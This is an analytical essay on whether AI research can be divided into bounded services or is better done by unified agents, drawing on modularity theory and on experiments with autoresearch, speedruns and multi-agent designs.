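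In the discussion under Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI safety, doubted that this could last. Dai argued that some useful services would need general reasoning. For example, a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be has few past cases to learn from. If developers built a general reasoner for such tasks, it could also replace many of the narrow services.

Something like this soon happened. OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. Developers now train a foundation model on very broad data and then adapt it to particular jobs with further training or written instructions. A single model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. In a 2023 update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler admits he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services.

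Cost is one reason to adapt a general model rather than train each service separately. Suppose a company wants 40 research services. If training each from scratch costs $50 million, it pays $2 billion. If it trains one general model for $1 billion and adapts it to each service for $5 million, it pays $1.2 billion. The general model is cheaper if the company wants 23 or more services. Ngo predicted this kind of saving when he argued that unifying services that need similar faculties would be more efficient.

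He expected the result to be the sort of AGI that worries safety researchers, but shared faculties don't have to produce it. One of Baldwin and Clark's six basic moves is to turn a function that several modules share into its own module. As Drexler argues, making the shared part general can even encourage specialisation, because a general model is so easy to adapt. In the example, a company can try ten versions of a service for what one used to cost, and under option theory the lower cost justifies running more trials.

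The shared model also makes the services less independent. If the model has a fault, every service built on it may share it, and a service that checks another's work may overlook the same errors. When the company replaces the model, it has to retest everything that relies on it.

Suppose that all four components of the computer in the earlier example improve or worsen together half the time, because they depend on the same underlying technology. The option value of the modular design is still $40, but that of the integral design rises from $15 to $27.50, so the advantage of modularity falls by half.

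By 2023, people who had followed the debate disagreed about which side foundation models favoured. Some thought they favoured the unified agent, because a few laboratories with a few very large models had emerged instead of the expected market in services. All the copies of a model also had the same knowledge and largely the same values, so if they acted together, they would behave more like one agent than like a society of competing services.

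Others answered that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was still a bounded service. It completed a request and stopped, and its copies didn't coordinate. They also expected specialisation to return, because it is wasteful to run a huge general model on a simple job that a smaller one can do. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* attributes to Drexler the similar view that coordinated small models could outcompete large ones on narrow tasks.

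The two sides were partly describing different things. A foundation model is an integrated system, and the industry that trains the largest ones is concentrated, but neither fact determines whether the research process is modular. Drexler had never assumed that many firms would provide the services, and he states in a section heading that automated research is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation.

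In 2019 he argued that an AGI agent would be more complex to build than a set of services, since it would have to combine every function in one system. He now accepts that language models undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)", that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought, and that people will probably build them. But he still knows of no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent is more valuable than an equally capable organisation of task-focused agents.

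The claim that a model completes a request and stops has held up less well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a book that warns of AI catastrophe, observes that laboratories are trying to make their systems act more like agents because users want it and it makes business sense. Gwern described the same pressure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which speeds up its work, although no system yet designs its own successor without people. These developments count against keeping people at every step, but they don't show whether the delegated work goes to one agent per project or to many services.

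### The arguments and the four quantities

| Argument | Quantity it concerns | What the industry theories add |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler: the tasks of AI development are loosely coupled | Loss at interfaces | They explain why this would favour services, but not whether it is true |
| Drexler: competing services can check each other | Spread of outcomes | Baldwin and Clark support it if the services fail independently |
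| Hanson: only tight coordination or contracts that are hard to write justify a large unit | Loss at interfaces and knowledge of dependencies | Christensen's conditions for a modular interface are much the same |
| Shah: end-to-end learning beats structured designs | Loss at interfaces | Christensen expects joint design to perform better, but how training achieves this is a fact about machine learning |
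| Ngo: people can't understand the best interfaces | Knowledge of dependencies | Christensen's theory implies that one developer must then make all the parts, but the premise is a fact about machine learning |
| Ngo: services that need the same faculties will merge | Spread of outcomes, which becomes less independent | Baldwin and Clark allow for a shared module, but the saving depends on how well training carries over between tasks |
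| Gwern: people slow the process down | Remaining demand, in the form of speed | Christensen's theory supports it while buyers still pay for speed |
| Gwern: systems learn better if they choose their own data and experiments | Loss at interfaces | Neither theory addresses it |
| McCluskey: people may accept a delay for the sake of safety | Remaining demand, in the form of speed | In Christensen's terms, speed is already sufficient for these buyers |

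Four of the nine arguments depend on the loss at interfaces. Hanson's evidence for them came from firms, and Shah's came from tasks such as image recognition, where one network turns an input into an answer that people can score. Neither compared a research agent with a set of services that had the same model, data and computing budget. The size of the loss probably also differs between tasks. Tuning hyperparameters has a clear score and few connections to the rest of a project, while interpreting a surprising result may depend on the whole project.

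Demand received the least attention in this dispute. Shah and Ngo ask which design will perform better in the end, but a laboratory that only wants to compare two data filters may not pay for the better performance.

McCluskey suggested that if developers had to give their systems broad, open-ended goals to compete, this would show that the services approach had failed. Longer projects alone wouldn't show this, because a company that gives an agent a month instead of an hour has still set a limit, although the agent makes many more decisions before anyone sees the result.

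## Whether AI research can be divided into separate parts

Neither Drexler nor his critics had measured how strongly the tasks of AI development depend on each other. The form of dependence can also differ. Baldwin contrasts step processes, in which every step is essential, with platform systems, which have an essential core and many optional additions. More parts and more variation tend to harm a step process and help a platform system, so their effect on AI research depends on which it resembles.

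### Step processes

Baldwin uses step processes to explain the large factories of the late nineteenth century. A sewing machine is useless if a part is missing, so a factory can finish machines only as fast as its slowest step. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the numbers of units that the N steps can handle in a week, the factory's weekly capacity is:

Q = min(q₁, q₂, …, q_N)

The step with the lowest capacity is the bottleneck. Suppose a laboratory's computers can run four experiments a week, while the teams that prepare data, write code and interpret results can each handle ten. The laboratory then completes four a week. If an AI system triples the speed of coding, the coding team can handle 30, but the laboratory still completes four, although each experiment may finish sooner because its code is ready earlier. Tripling the number of computers would raise output to ten rather than twelve, because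 the data and interpretation teams can handle only ten.

In practice, each step's capacity varies from week to week. Baldwin derives two propositions from this that hold whatever the pattern of variation. First, adding a step never raises expected output and may lower it. If the new step can handle more than the current bottleneck that week, output doesn't change, and if it can handle less, it becomes the bottleneck. Second, making any step more variable without changing its average also never raises expected output and may lower it, because a good week at one step is wasted if another step is slower, whereas a bad week holds up the whole process.

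Both propositions assume that nobody manages the process. But factory managers looked for and removed bottlenecks, and kept stocks of half-finished goods between steps. These buffers let each step continue when a neighbouring step slows down, which in effect makes the process modular, but they cost money and lengthen the time from start to finish. A queue of experiments that are ready to run is a similar buffer, although earlier results can make a planned experiment no longer worth running.

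Quality can also depend on every step. In *O-Ring Automation*, the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb study work in which the quality of the whole is the product of the quality of each task. If a team gets each of five tasks right 90% of the time, it gets the whole project right only 59% of the time. Raising one task to 99% brings this to 65%, and raising all five brings it to 95%. Gans and Goldfarb also argue that when a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and can do them better. The value of automating a task therefore depends on which other tasks the firm has automated, so estimates made one task at a time can be wrong. In the laboratory above, faster coding wouldn't increase the number of experiments, but it could improve them if the coders spent the saved time choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

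### Platform systems

A games console is a platform system. Without the console the games are worthless, but a player can leave out any game and still enjoy the rest. Baldwin's formula for the value of such a system is:

V = P × [E max(a₁, 0; k₁) + E max(a₂, 0; k₂) + …]

P is 1 if the core is present and 0 if it isn't. Each term in the brackets is the expected value of the best of k versions of one optional addition, or zero if no version is worth having.

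An extra option can't lower the total value, because users can ignore it. More variation can't lower it either, because users can reject bad results. Merton's result implies that dividing an addition into independent modules also can't lower the total value.

A small example shows the contrast. Suppose each step in a process handles seven units in an average week, with good and bad weeks equally likely, and each addition to a platform is equally likely to gain or lose a fixed amount.

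| Number of steps or additions | Step process, 7 ± 1 each | Step process, 7 ± 3 each | Platform, ± 1 each | Platform, ± 3 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

In AI research, the core could be a training recipe, meaning the code, data and settings that produce a model. The optional additions would be changes that researchers keep only if they improve the score.

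A laboratory can be both kinds of system. Running an experiment is a step process, since it needs data, code, computers and someone to read the result. The recipe that the experiments improve may be a platform. The bottleneck then limits how many versions the laboratory can try, but wide variation in the results is still useful. An improvement to the recipe can also ease the bottleneck. If a change halves the computing needed for each training run, the same computers can run eight experiments a week instead of four.

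The platform formula assumes that each addition has the same value whatever else is in the system. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, gives a reason to doubt this for machine learning. It warns that a trained model mixes its inputs together, so changing one can alter the weight the model gives to all the others. The paper calls this the CACE principle, for "changing anything changes everything", and also applies it to training settings and data selection. If the principle were literally true, no improvement to a recipe would keep its value once the next one was added.

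### Whether improvements add up

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, let an AI agent rewrite the code that trains a small language model. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes the set-up, which Karpathy called autoresearch. The agent had one file to edit, one score to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment. In two days it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. According to freeCodeCamp, a programming tutorial site, the gains from those changes were cumulative.

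The gains accumulate almost by construction, because the agent tests each new change on code that already contains the earlier ones, so their accumulation is not evidence of a platform system. Suppose that change A saves six minutes by itself, change B also saves six, and the two together save eight. If the agent tests A first, it will record six minutes for A and two for B, which gives the correct total. Two teams that tested A and B separately would expect to save twelve. Autoresearch therefore shows that a single search can build up many improvements, but not that separate services could have found the same improvements and combined them afterwards.

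Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the gains from making changes separately with the gain from making them together. They took well-known improvements to language models, such as better optimisers and ways of normalising the numbers inside a network, and measured how much less computing a model needed to reach the same score with each one. Independent gains multiply, so two changes that each halve the computing should together cut it to a quarter. Multiplying the separate results gives a 21.7-fold gain in training efficiency, but the measured gain from all the changes together was 7.9-fold. A developer who budgeted from the separate results would have needed almost three times as much computing as expected.

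The improvements overlap a lot, but most of their benefit remains when they are combined. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed score as fast as possible, also shows improvements from many people accumulating in one recipe. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that contributors cut the time from 45 minutes in early 2024 to three minutes in January 2025. By then they had combined at least a dozen techniques, and after a pause of several months they cut the time by another 20%. By March 2026 the record was below a minute and a half. The contest's history leaves out failed attempts, so we can't tell from it how often a good idea stopped working when combined with others.

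Two experiments by Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training AI, provide some of that missing information. Both used a version of the contest in which only the optimiser, the starting values and related settings may change, and the score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

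The agents were good at combining methods but poor at judging how the methods affected each other. They kept adding components and rarely tried removing one. When the researchers had the leading agent remove components one at a time and retune some settings, its record improved by about 20 steps, a third of its lead over the human baseline, because some components had been making its results worse.

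The agents also gave up on some ideas too early. They often tested a new optimiser without first adjusting the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and dropped it when the result was poor. In the first round, Prime Intellect suspected that they had wrongly abandoned an optimiser called SOAP for this reason. Both agents' final recipes used a form of SOAP.

In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported on 153 longer runs by 18 models without internet access. Almost all the models found similar ideas, but the best ones treated every earlier result as true only for the recipe they had tested it on. After each accepted change, they tested the other components again and dropped any that no longer helped. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms that had produced its previous record, because a new normalisation method had made them useless. Claude Opus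 5 set a new record by returning to a setting it had already tuned. Claude Fable 5 began to test pairs of changes that made results worse separately but better together, like the pairs that one-at-a-time search missed in Brusoni and colleagues' example.

Kimi K3 also found that a part can do better on its own test while making the whole system worse. It made one calculation inside the optimiser almost mathematically exact, but training with the new version came out slightly worse. A service that delivered the new calculation without testing it in training would have counted it as a success.

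Fable 5 accumulated changes that took it from a baseline of 3,290 steps to 2,726, against a human record of 2,600, so "changing anything changes everything" is too strong a description of these results. But an improvement's value depended on what else was in the recipe, and keeping track of this takes extra trials. If a team accepts 20 changes and retests all the changes accepted so far after each one, it needs 210 further tests (1 + 2 + … + 20). This is practical when one training run takes minutes, but much less so when it takes weeks. In Baldwin and Clark's formula, the extra tests would add to Z, the cost that a change imposes on other parts.

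These experiments don't show that data, kernels and optimisers depend on each other in the same way, because Prime Intellect's agents could change little beyond the optimiser. In the toy research project, everything the agents changed would fall inside the module for code and experiments, and Simon's nearly decomposable systems also have strong connections inside each part. Gundlach and colleagues tested a wider range of changes, including some to the network's design, but they didn't test data selection themselves.

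### Whether improvements transfer to larger models

For services that test their work on small models, whether improvements hold at larger sizes matters as much as whether they add up.

Karpathy's agent worked on a 12-layer model from nanochat, his project for training small language models cheaply. The project records how long a machine with eight processors takes to match GPT-2. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) and nanochat's *Leaderboard* list these improvements in early 2026:

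| Change | Hours before | Hours after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less precise arithmetic, with a larger model trained on less text | 3.04 | 2.91 | 4% |
| Twice the batch size | 2.91 | 2.76 | 5% |
| A different dataset | 2.76 | 2.02 | 27% |
| Changes found by autoresearch | 2.02 | 1.80 | 11% |

The changes in the last row came from the 12-layer model and also worked on a 24-layer one. The batch size, which is the amount of text a model processes between updates, did not carry over. The value Karpathy had tuned on 12 layers was half of what a 26-layer model needed. He then added a formula that sets the batch size from the number of layers. The project also accepts only changes that work for models of every depth. Both are design rules in Baldwin and Clark's sense. Because of the formula, someone who changes another part of nanochat doesn't need to know how batch size depends on depth.

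A model with 24 layers is still small. Kahn reports that autoresearch dealt with 630 lines of code, and that the code for training a leading model is orders of magnitude longer. Karpathy expected the large laboratories to adopt the method anyway, with many agents tuning small models and passing the most promising ideas up to larger ones. This would work well if the ranking of ideas tested on small models predicted their ranking on large ones.

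Gundlach and colleagues found that gains measured on small models often hold on larger ones, but with important exceptions. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested individual changes on small models, most improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains from updating an early Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, hardly depended on the model's size, so a small-scale search should give accurate results for changes like these.

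The two largest gains did depend on scale. One came from replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text in sequence, with the Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a modest score and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the difference was about 77 times at 2017 computing budgets. The other gain came from a new rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. The two rules were about equally efficient over the range of sizes on which researchers had developed the old one, so small trials would have shown little reason to switch.

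On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The Transformer replaced the structure that the other components had to fit into, and the new budget rule changed the balance between model and data, so neither change replaced one module and left the rest as it was. A service responsible only for data, or only for the optimiser, would have had no reason to look for either change.

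The 88% figure is extrapolated, since the largest model trained in the experiments had 29 million parameters and leading models have many thousands of times more. The reconstruction also accounts for only a 3,360-fold gain, not the full 22,000-fold gain. The unexplained part could include many separable improvements, but it could also include more changes that help only at large scale.

At least one AI-run project on a different kind of question had trouble with scale. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents achieved 97% of the possible improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers who worked for about a week. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

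### Assembling a leading model

In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that AI systems will get much better at each narrow task in AI development while people still struggle to combine the results. He expects this difficulty to grow as models become more complex. He thinks the best researchers stand out by making many ideas work together, a very different skill from improving a single score.

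His main example is post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially in gaining it without damaging the model's other abilities. This is harder than autoresearch because a change that improves the main score may harm other abilities. If a change has a 5% chance of harming each of 20 other abilities, and these risks are independent, the chance that it harms none of them is only 36% (0.95 to the power 20). When every ability is essential, the model resembles a step process more than a platform, because one bad result can spoil the whole model.

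Lambert also doubts that thousands of agents working in parallel would help in proportion to their number, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. Option theory likewise implies that similar attempts add less than independent ones. The best of ten independent attempts is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If half the variance in the results is common to all ten, the best is only about 1.1 above, roughly the same as with four or five independent attempts.

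Lambert argues from his experience of doing the work and gives no measurements. He also points to AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the design of neural networks, which people were very enthusiastic about when he was a doctoral student but which never changed his job. Responding to a similar comparison, Karpathy said the older methods were far weaker because they couldn't write arbitrary code or learn from previous experiments as a language model can. This answers the comparison with AutoML but not Lambert's point about combining many goals, since autoresearch had only one goal.

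### Which parts of the work separate most easily

Kernels, the programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip, are the clearest case of a separable part. A faster kernel should return the same numbers as the old one, so engineers can test it without training a model. Anthropic evaluates its models on a similar task, speeding up training code that must still pass the same correctness checks, and the speedups have been very large. The separation is weaker when the faster program returns different numbers. Less precise arithmetic made each of nanochat's training steps slightly worse but much quicker, but the record that introduced it also changed the model's size and the amount of training text, so nobody can tell from that record how much of the saving came from the arithmetic alone.

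A whole optimiser separates well from the rest of the training setup. Muon, for example, came out of the NanoGPT speedrun and was later used to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Prime Intellect's agents found that an optimiser's internal components are harder to separate from one another.

A dataset is technically easy to swap. In nanochat, the swap took little more than a download and a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into units for the model. But Karpathy had tried three other datasets without success before the fourth saved 27%, more than twice the percentage saved by all the changes from autoresearch. Option theory favours many trials for a part whose results vary this widely. The swap also made the model's error on held-out text incomparable with earlier runs, because that text had changed too. The researchers had to rely on a noisier measure until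 they had a new baseline.

Tests are therefore easy to add but hard to replace. Anyone can write a new test and run it on an existing model, but a team that replaces the test it uses to decide which changes to keep may have to reconsider everything it accepted under the old one. Random variation between runs is also a problem. When Karpathy trained one recipe seven times, four of the models beat GPT-2's score and three fell short, so a service that relied on a single run could easily have rejected that recipe.

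Reinforcement-learning environments are sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring, such as programming problems with tests. Developers can build these environments separately, but disagree about whether to train on them separately. According to Interconnects, the developers of MAI-Thinking-1 trained three specialist models, trained a single model on the specialists' worked solutions, and then gave it a final round of training. GLM-5 was trained on reasoning, agent tasks and general tasks in turn, while Kimi K2.5 was trained on several kinds of task together. Training specialists separately adds a stage to combine them. It may also reduce performance, but comparing these models wouldn't show by how much, because they also differ in size, data and computing.

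There is least evidence that the choice of research direction can be separated from the rest of the work. People chose the problem and the scoring method for Anthropic's project on weak supervision. In Prime Intellect's first experiment, agents that had to propose new ideas failed to improve on the baseline. Neither case is a direct test, because the goal was fixed in advance, and choosing the goal is the most important decision. Anthropic ran a closer test using 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A model judged Claude Mythos Preview's suggested next step to be better than the researcher's in 64% of them. But Claude Mythos Preview had seen all of the preceding work, and the judge knew how the session ended. A service that received only a short summary would have had neither advantage.

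The table below sorts the six parts by how separable this evidence suggests they are. Most of the evidence is from small models, and the order of the middle rows is uncertain.

| Part of AI research | How separable | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels | High, if the output must stay the same | How often a kernel that changes the numbers slightly harms a long training run |
| Optimisers | High as whole units, low for the components inside them | Whether the best choice depends on the data |
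| Data filtering | Moderate to high, but a swap can disturb the tokenizer and the evaluation | Whether small models rank filters in the same order as large ones |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Moderate to build, uncertain to train on | A comparison of separate and joint training with the same model, tasks and computing |
| Evaluation | High for adding a test, low for replacing the one that decides what to keep | How well scores on small models predict usefulness to customers |
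| Choice of direction | Low | Any trial in which separate services choose the questions and people later compare the results |

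## Experiments comparing single agents with divided pipelines

Most of the evidence on separability so far comes from changing one part of a training recipe at a time. A more direct approach is to compare how a divided system and an undivided one do the same work. Researchers ran many such experiments in 2025 and 2026, but most used web searches, office tasks or programming instead of AI research.

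### What a fair comparison needs

The single agent and the pipeline should use the same model, because otherwise a better model could explain the result. They should also have the same budget. Suppose three copies of an agent that solves 35% of its tasks attempt each task separately. If their failures are independent and a test can identify a correct answer, at least one copy will succeed on 73% of tasks (1 − 0.65³). But the three copies cost three times as much as one attempt, and a single agent given three attempts would do equally well. The task should also resemble research, in which experiments cost money and later decisions depend on earlier results.

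Reports often use "multi-agent" for designs that have little in common. In a fixed pipeline, specialised stages pass work along in a set order, as in the divided version of the toy research project. Parallel copies are instances of one general agent that work at the same time, usually under a lead agent that assigns the work and merges the answers. A continuous agent does everything in one context, which is the running record of text available to a model while it works. Only the fixed pipeline is close to services in Drexler's sense, because its designers decide beforehand what each stage does and what it hands over. A success for parallel copies is therefore weak evidence for AI services.

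*FML-bench* (2026) applies these controls to AI research. It runs six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, three times each, all using GPT-5.4 and limited to 100 steps per run. Two of the six are versions of the AI Scientist, which Sakana AI built to take a project from an idea to a written paper. The first version works from code templates prepared by people for particular topics, while the second needs no template and searches through a branching tree of experiments. A template acts as a design rule because it determines where a new idea goes in the code. Without one, the system can attempt projects that nobody prepared for, but more can go wrong. Comparing the two versions as Sakana released them could also mean comparing different models, which FML-bench avoids by using the same model in both. Its budgets are only roughly equal, because one agent's step may use more computation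 than another's.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) isolates the effect of memory by holding the model, time limit and scoring constant. An agent works through a series of research tasks, either in one session that keeps its files and earlier feedback or as a new instance that starts each task without them. This tests whether continuous context helps from one task to the next, whereas the comparisons below test whether it helps within a single task.

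### Gathering information and writing code

In June 2025, two AI companies published apparently opposite advice a day apart. Anthropic described Claude Research, in which a lead agent sends out subagents to search for information at the same time. According to Anthropic, a lead Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on an internal test of research questions. The programmer Simon Willison, who had been sceptical of such systems, wrote that Anthropic's description had changed his mind.

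The budgets were very unequal. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* notes that the system used 3.75 times as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write) as a single agent, and 15 times as many as a simple chat. *Multi-Agent Systems Are Really About Designing Parallel Work*, by the blogger daniel-guooo, reports that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance in Anthropic's own analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web.

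We therefore can't treat the 90.2% as the gain from dividing the work. But a single agent may not be able to make good use of 3.75 times as many tokens, because everything it reads has to fit in one context. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* attributes part of the gain to spreading the work over separate contexts.

Baldwin and Clark's theory would predict a gain on this kind of task. Floyd's *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* gives the example of finding every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. That takes about a hundred independent look-ups, and the lead agent can discard a bad answer without redoing the rest.

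Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, argued against multi-agent designs. In *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl, 2025), its co-founder Walden Yan compared splitting a task between agents to a game of telephone, in which information gets lost. He gave the example of a copy of the video game Flappy Bird, where the background and the bird may not match if different agents draw them. According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the company's principles, agents should share the full record of their work because a subagent that sees only a summary will misread its task.

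Floyd points out that sharing the record doesn't solve this problem. Agents that all have the whole assignment still make their own choices about style and scale. In Eppinger and colleagues' terms, the tasks are coupled. Christensen's theory would predict a loss because nobody has specified the style that the parts must share. Anthropic's advice is therefore compatible with Cognition's. ByteByteGo reports that systems like Anthropic's are less effective for tightly interdependent work such as coding.

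Ten months later, Cognition wrote that a narrower class of multi-agent systems now worked, in which several agents contribute intelligence but only one writes. In the clearest case, summarized in ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a separate review agent looks for mistakes after Devin writes a set of changes. It finds an average of two bugs per set, and 58% of them are severe.

Cognition deliberately gives the reviewer none of the writer's history, although a year earlier it had recommended sharing everything. Models reason less well as their context grows, and a fresh reader has to work out what the code does from the code alone. The reviewer is close to a service in Drexler's sense, with a bounded job and a narrow interface. Its findings are also options, because Devin can ignore any that don't fit the user's instructions. Cognition's figures don't show how many of these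 bugs Devin would have found by spending the same number of tokens rereading its own code.

Cognition had less success when it let a small, fast model, SWE-1.5, consult a stronger one, because SWE-1.5 was poor at judging when it needed help and what to ask. The arrangement worked better between two leading models, each of which could pass on the tasks that the other did best. This fits Christensen's expectation that interfaces do the most harm where performance falls short, since a model that struggles with a task also has trouble explaining the difficulty to another model.

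### Equal limits on work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the broadest controlled comparison. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, with the same tools and instructions throughout. Each model worked as a single agent and in four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In centralised teams, a lead agent assigned the work and checked it. Decentralised teams debated until they agreed, and hybrid teams had a lead agent and some direct discussion. None of these teams is a fixed pipeline, and most resemble parallel copies.

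| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

The financial questions were well suited to being divided among agents. One agent could study regulatory news, another company filings and a third the effect on operations, and the lead agent combined the findings. The planning tasks had only a few steps, each dependent on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and only the third agent did any necessary work.

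Modularity theory predicts gains where the parts are separable and losses where they are not, which matches both results. The independent teams are a more specific test of option theory. They scored 37% on average, compared with 47% for single agents, even though they made several attempts at each task. The program that joined their answers didn't compare them or reject any, so these teams made extra attempts without gaining any options.

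Averaged over all tasks and team designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, so neither approach has a general advantage. The budgets were equal only in that each system had the same maximum amount of work. Centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents but had only a third as many successes per token, so they must have used more tokens. Single agents would have looked better if Kim and colleagues had adjusted the results for tokens actually used.

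Coordination also grows faster than team size. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns, or rounds of reasoning and response, that each system took. Single agents averaged about seven turns. The curve predicts 69 for a team of six and 157 for a team of ten, though both figures are extrapolations from smaller teams.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a different limit in application development. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and then rose, while total token use kept rising as agents were added. These figures don't measure how well the applications worked. The best team size seems to depend on the task and how the agents communicate.

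### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. Teams helped most with financial analysis, where single agents did badly, and hurt performance most on planning, where single agents did fairly well. This looks like the reverse of Christensen's order, in which integrated designs come first.

Option theory offers a simple explanation for part of this pattern. If a test can recognise a correct answer, making three independent attempts instead of one raises a success rate of 35% by about 38 percentage points. It raises a rate of 5% by only nine points, and a rate of 90% by only ten because there is little room to improve. Extra attempts therefore help most on moderately difficult tasks, and their advantage should disappear as models approach a perfect score.

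The conflict with Christensen is also less direct than it looks. He expects modular products to win later on price, speed of delivery or flexibility, and a test that scores only accuracy doesn't measure those advantages. The teams also cost more than single agents, whereas the modular products he describes are usually cheaper. Buyers may also differ in the accuracy they need, so a score of 45% could be enough for some and far too low for others.

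The exact threshold deserves little weight. Single agents solved 63% of the office tasks, yet one team design did slightly better. Single agents solved only 34% of the command-line tasks, yet teams hardly helped. Kim and colleagues' statistical model correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the cases they held back to test it, but it explained only 37% of the variation in success rates. Kim and colleagues used only 20 examples for each software and command-line test, so an individual result could be wrong by about 20 points in either direction.

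### Pipelines and copies at equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the budget more strictly. They gave a single agent and several divided designs the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The tasks were questions that require linking several facts.

Their theoretical argument uses the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that one agent writes from C for the next. Then I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than the material they were written from, so an ideal agent that sees all the material does at least as well as an ideal team that works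 from messages. Like Gwern's proof that an agent can match any tool, this argument concerns ideal systems. A real model may make poor use of what it can see.

The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. In the sequential pipeline, a planner breaks the question into steps and each step passes its result to the next. In the design with parallel copies, each copy answers the whole question and a judge picks one answer.

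| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential pipeline | Parallel copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

A limit of 100 tokens is too small for useful reasoning in any design. At higher limits, the pipeline stays about four points behind the single agent, which suggests that the handovers cause the loss. The parallel copies are far behind at 1,000 tokens, when each has only a fraction of the budget, but almost catch up at 10,000, so it matters to distinguish them from pipelines.

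Christensen's theory predicts that the pipeline will lose. Option theory would predict a better result from the copies, since picking the best of several answers should beat a single attempt. But that gain depends on independent attempts and a reliable test. This design may have lacked both, because copies of one model may make the same mistakes and the judge doesn't have the correct answer.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, Tran and Kiela found 124 questions that only the single agent answered correctly and 72 that only the pipeline did. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared somewhere in the pipeline's reasoning but not in its final answer. On the 72, the pipeline considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent.

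The pipeline did better than the single agent when the material they worked from was badly corrupted. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was ahead, but the pipeline was clearly ahead when they replaced 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead without reversing it. A long project's record of failed runs and abandoned ideas might confuse an agent in a similar way, although no one has shown that such records are as confusing as text with most of its tokens replaced.

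These are short questions with known answers, and the agents had no tools and ran no experiments. The planner made up new steps for each question, so even this pipeline differs from one whose stages people designed and tuned in advance. A specialised stage might work well enough to make up for what is lost in the handovers.

### Comparisons on AI research

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) compares a single-agent baseline with two multi-agent designs for improving machine-learning programs. In one, subagents explore different ideas in parallel and then combine their results. In the other, expert agents hand their work to one another before they run anything. All three designs keep a shared record, and agents work on separate copies of the code so they can't overwrite each other's changes.

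The expert team broke down more easily because several agents wrote parts of the same code, as Cognition had warned. But with a large computing budget, it managed the coordinated thinking needed for complex changes to a program's structure. Baldwin and Clark's separate options miss joint changes of this kind. The result suggests that specialists can find them if they agree on a plan first, though this takes more computing and leads to more failures.

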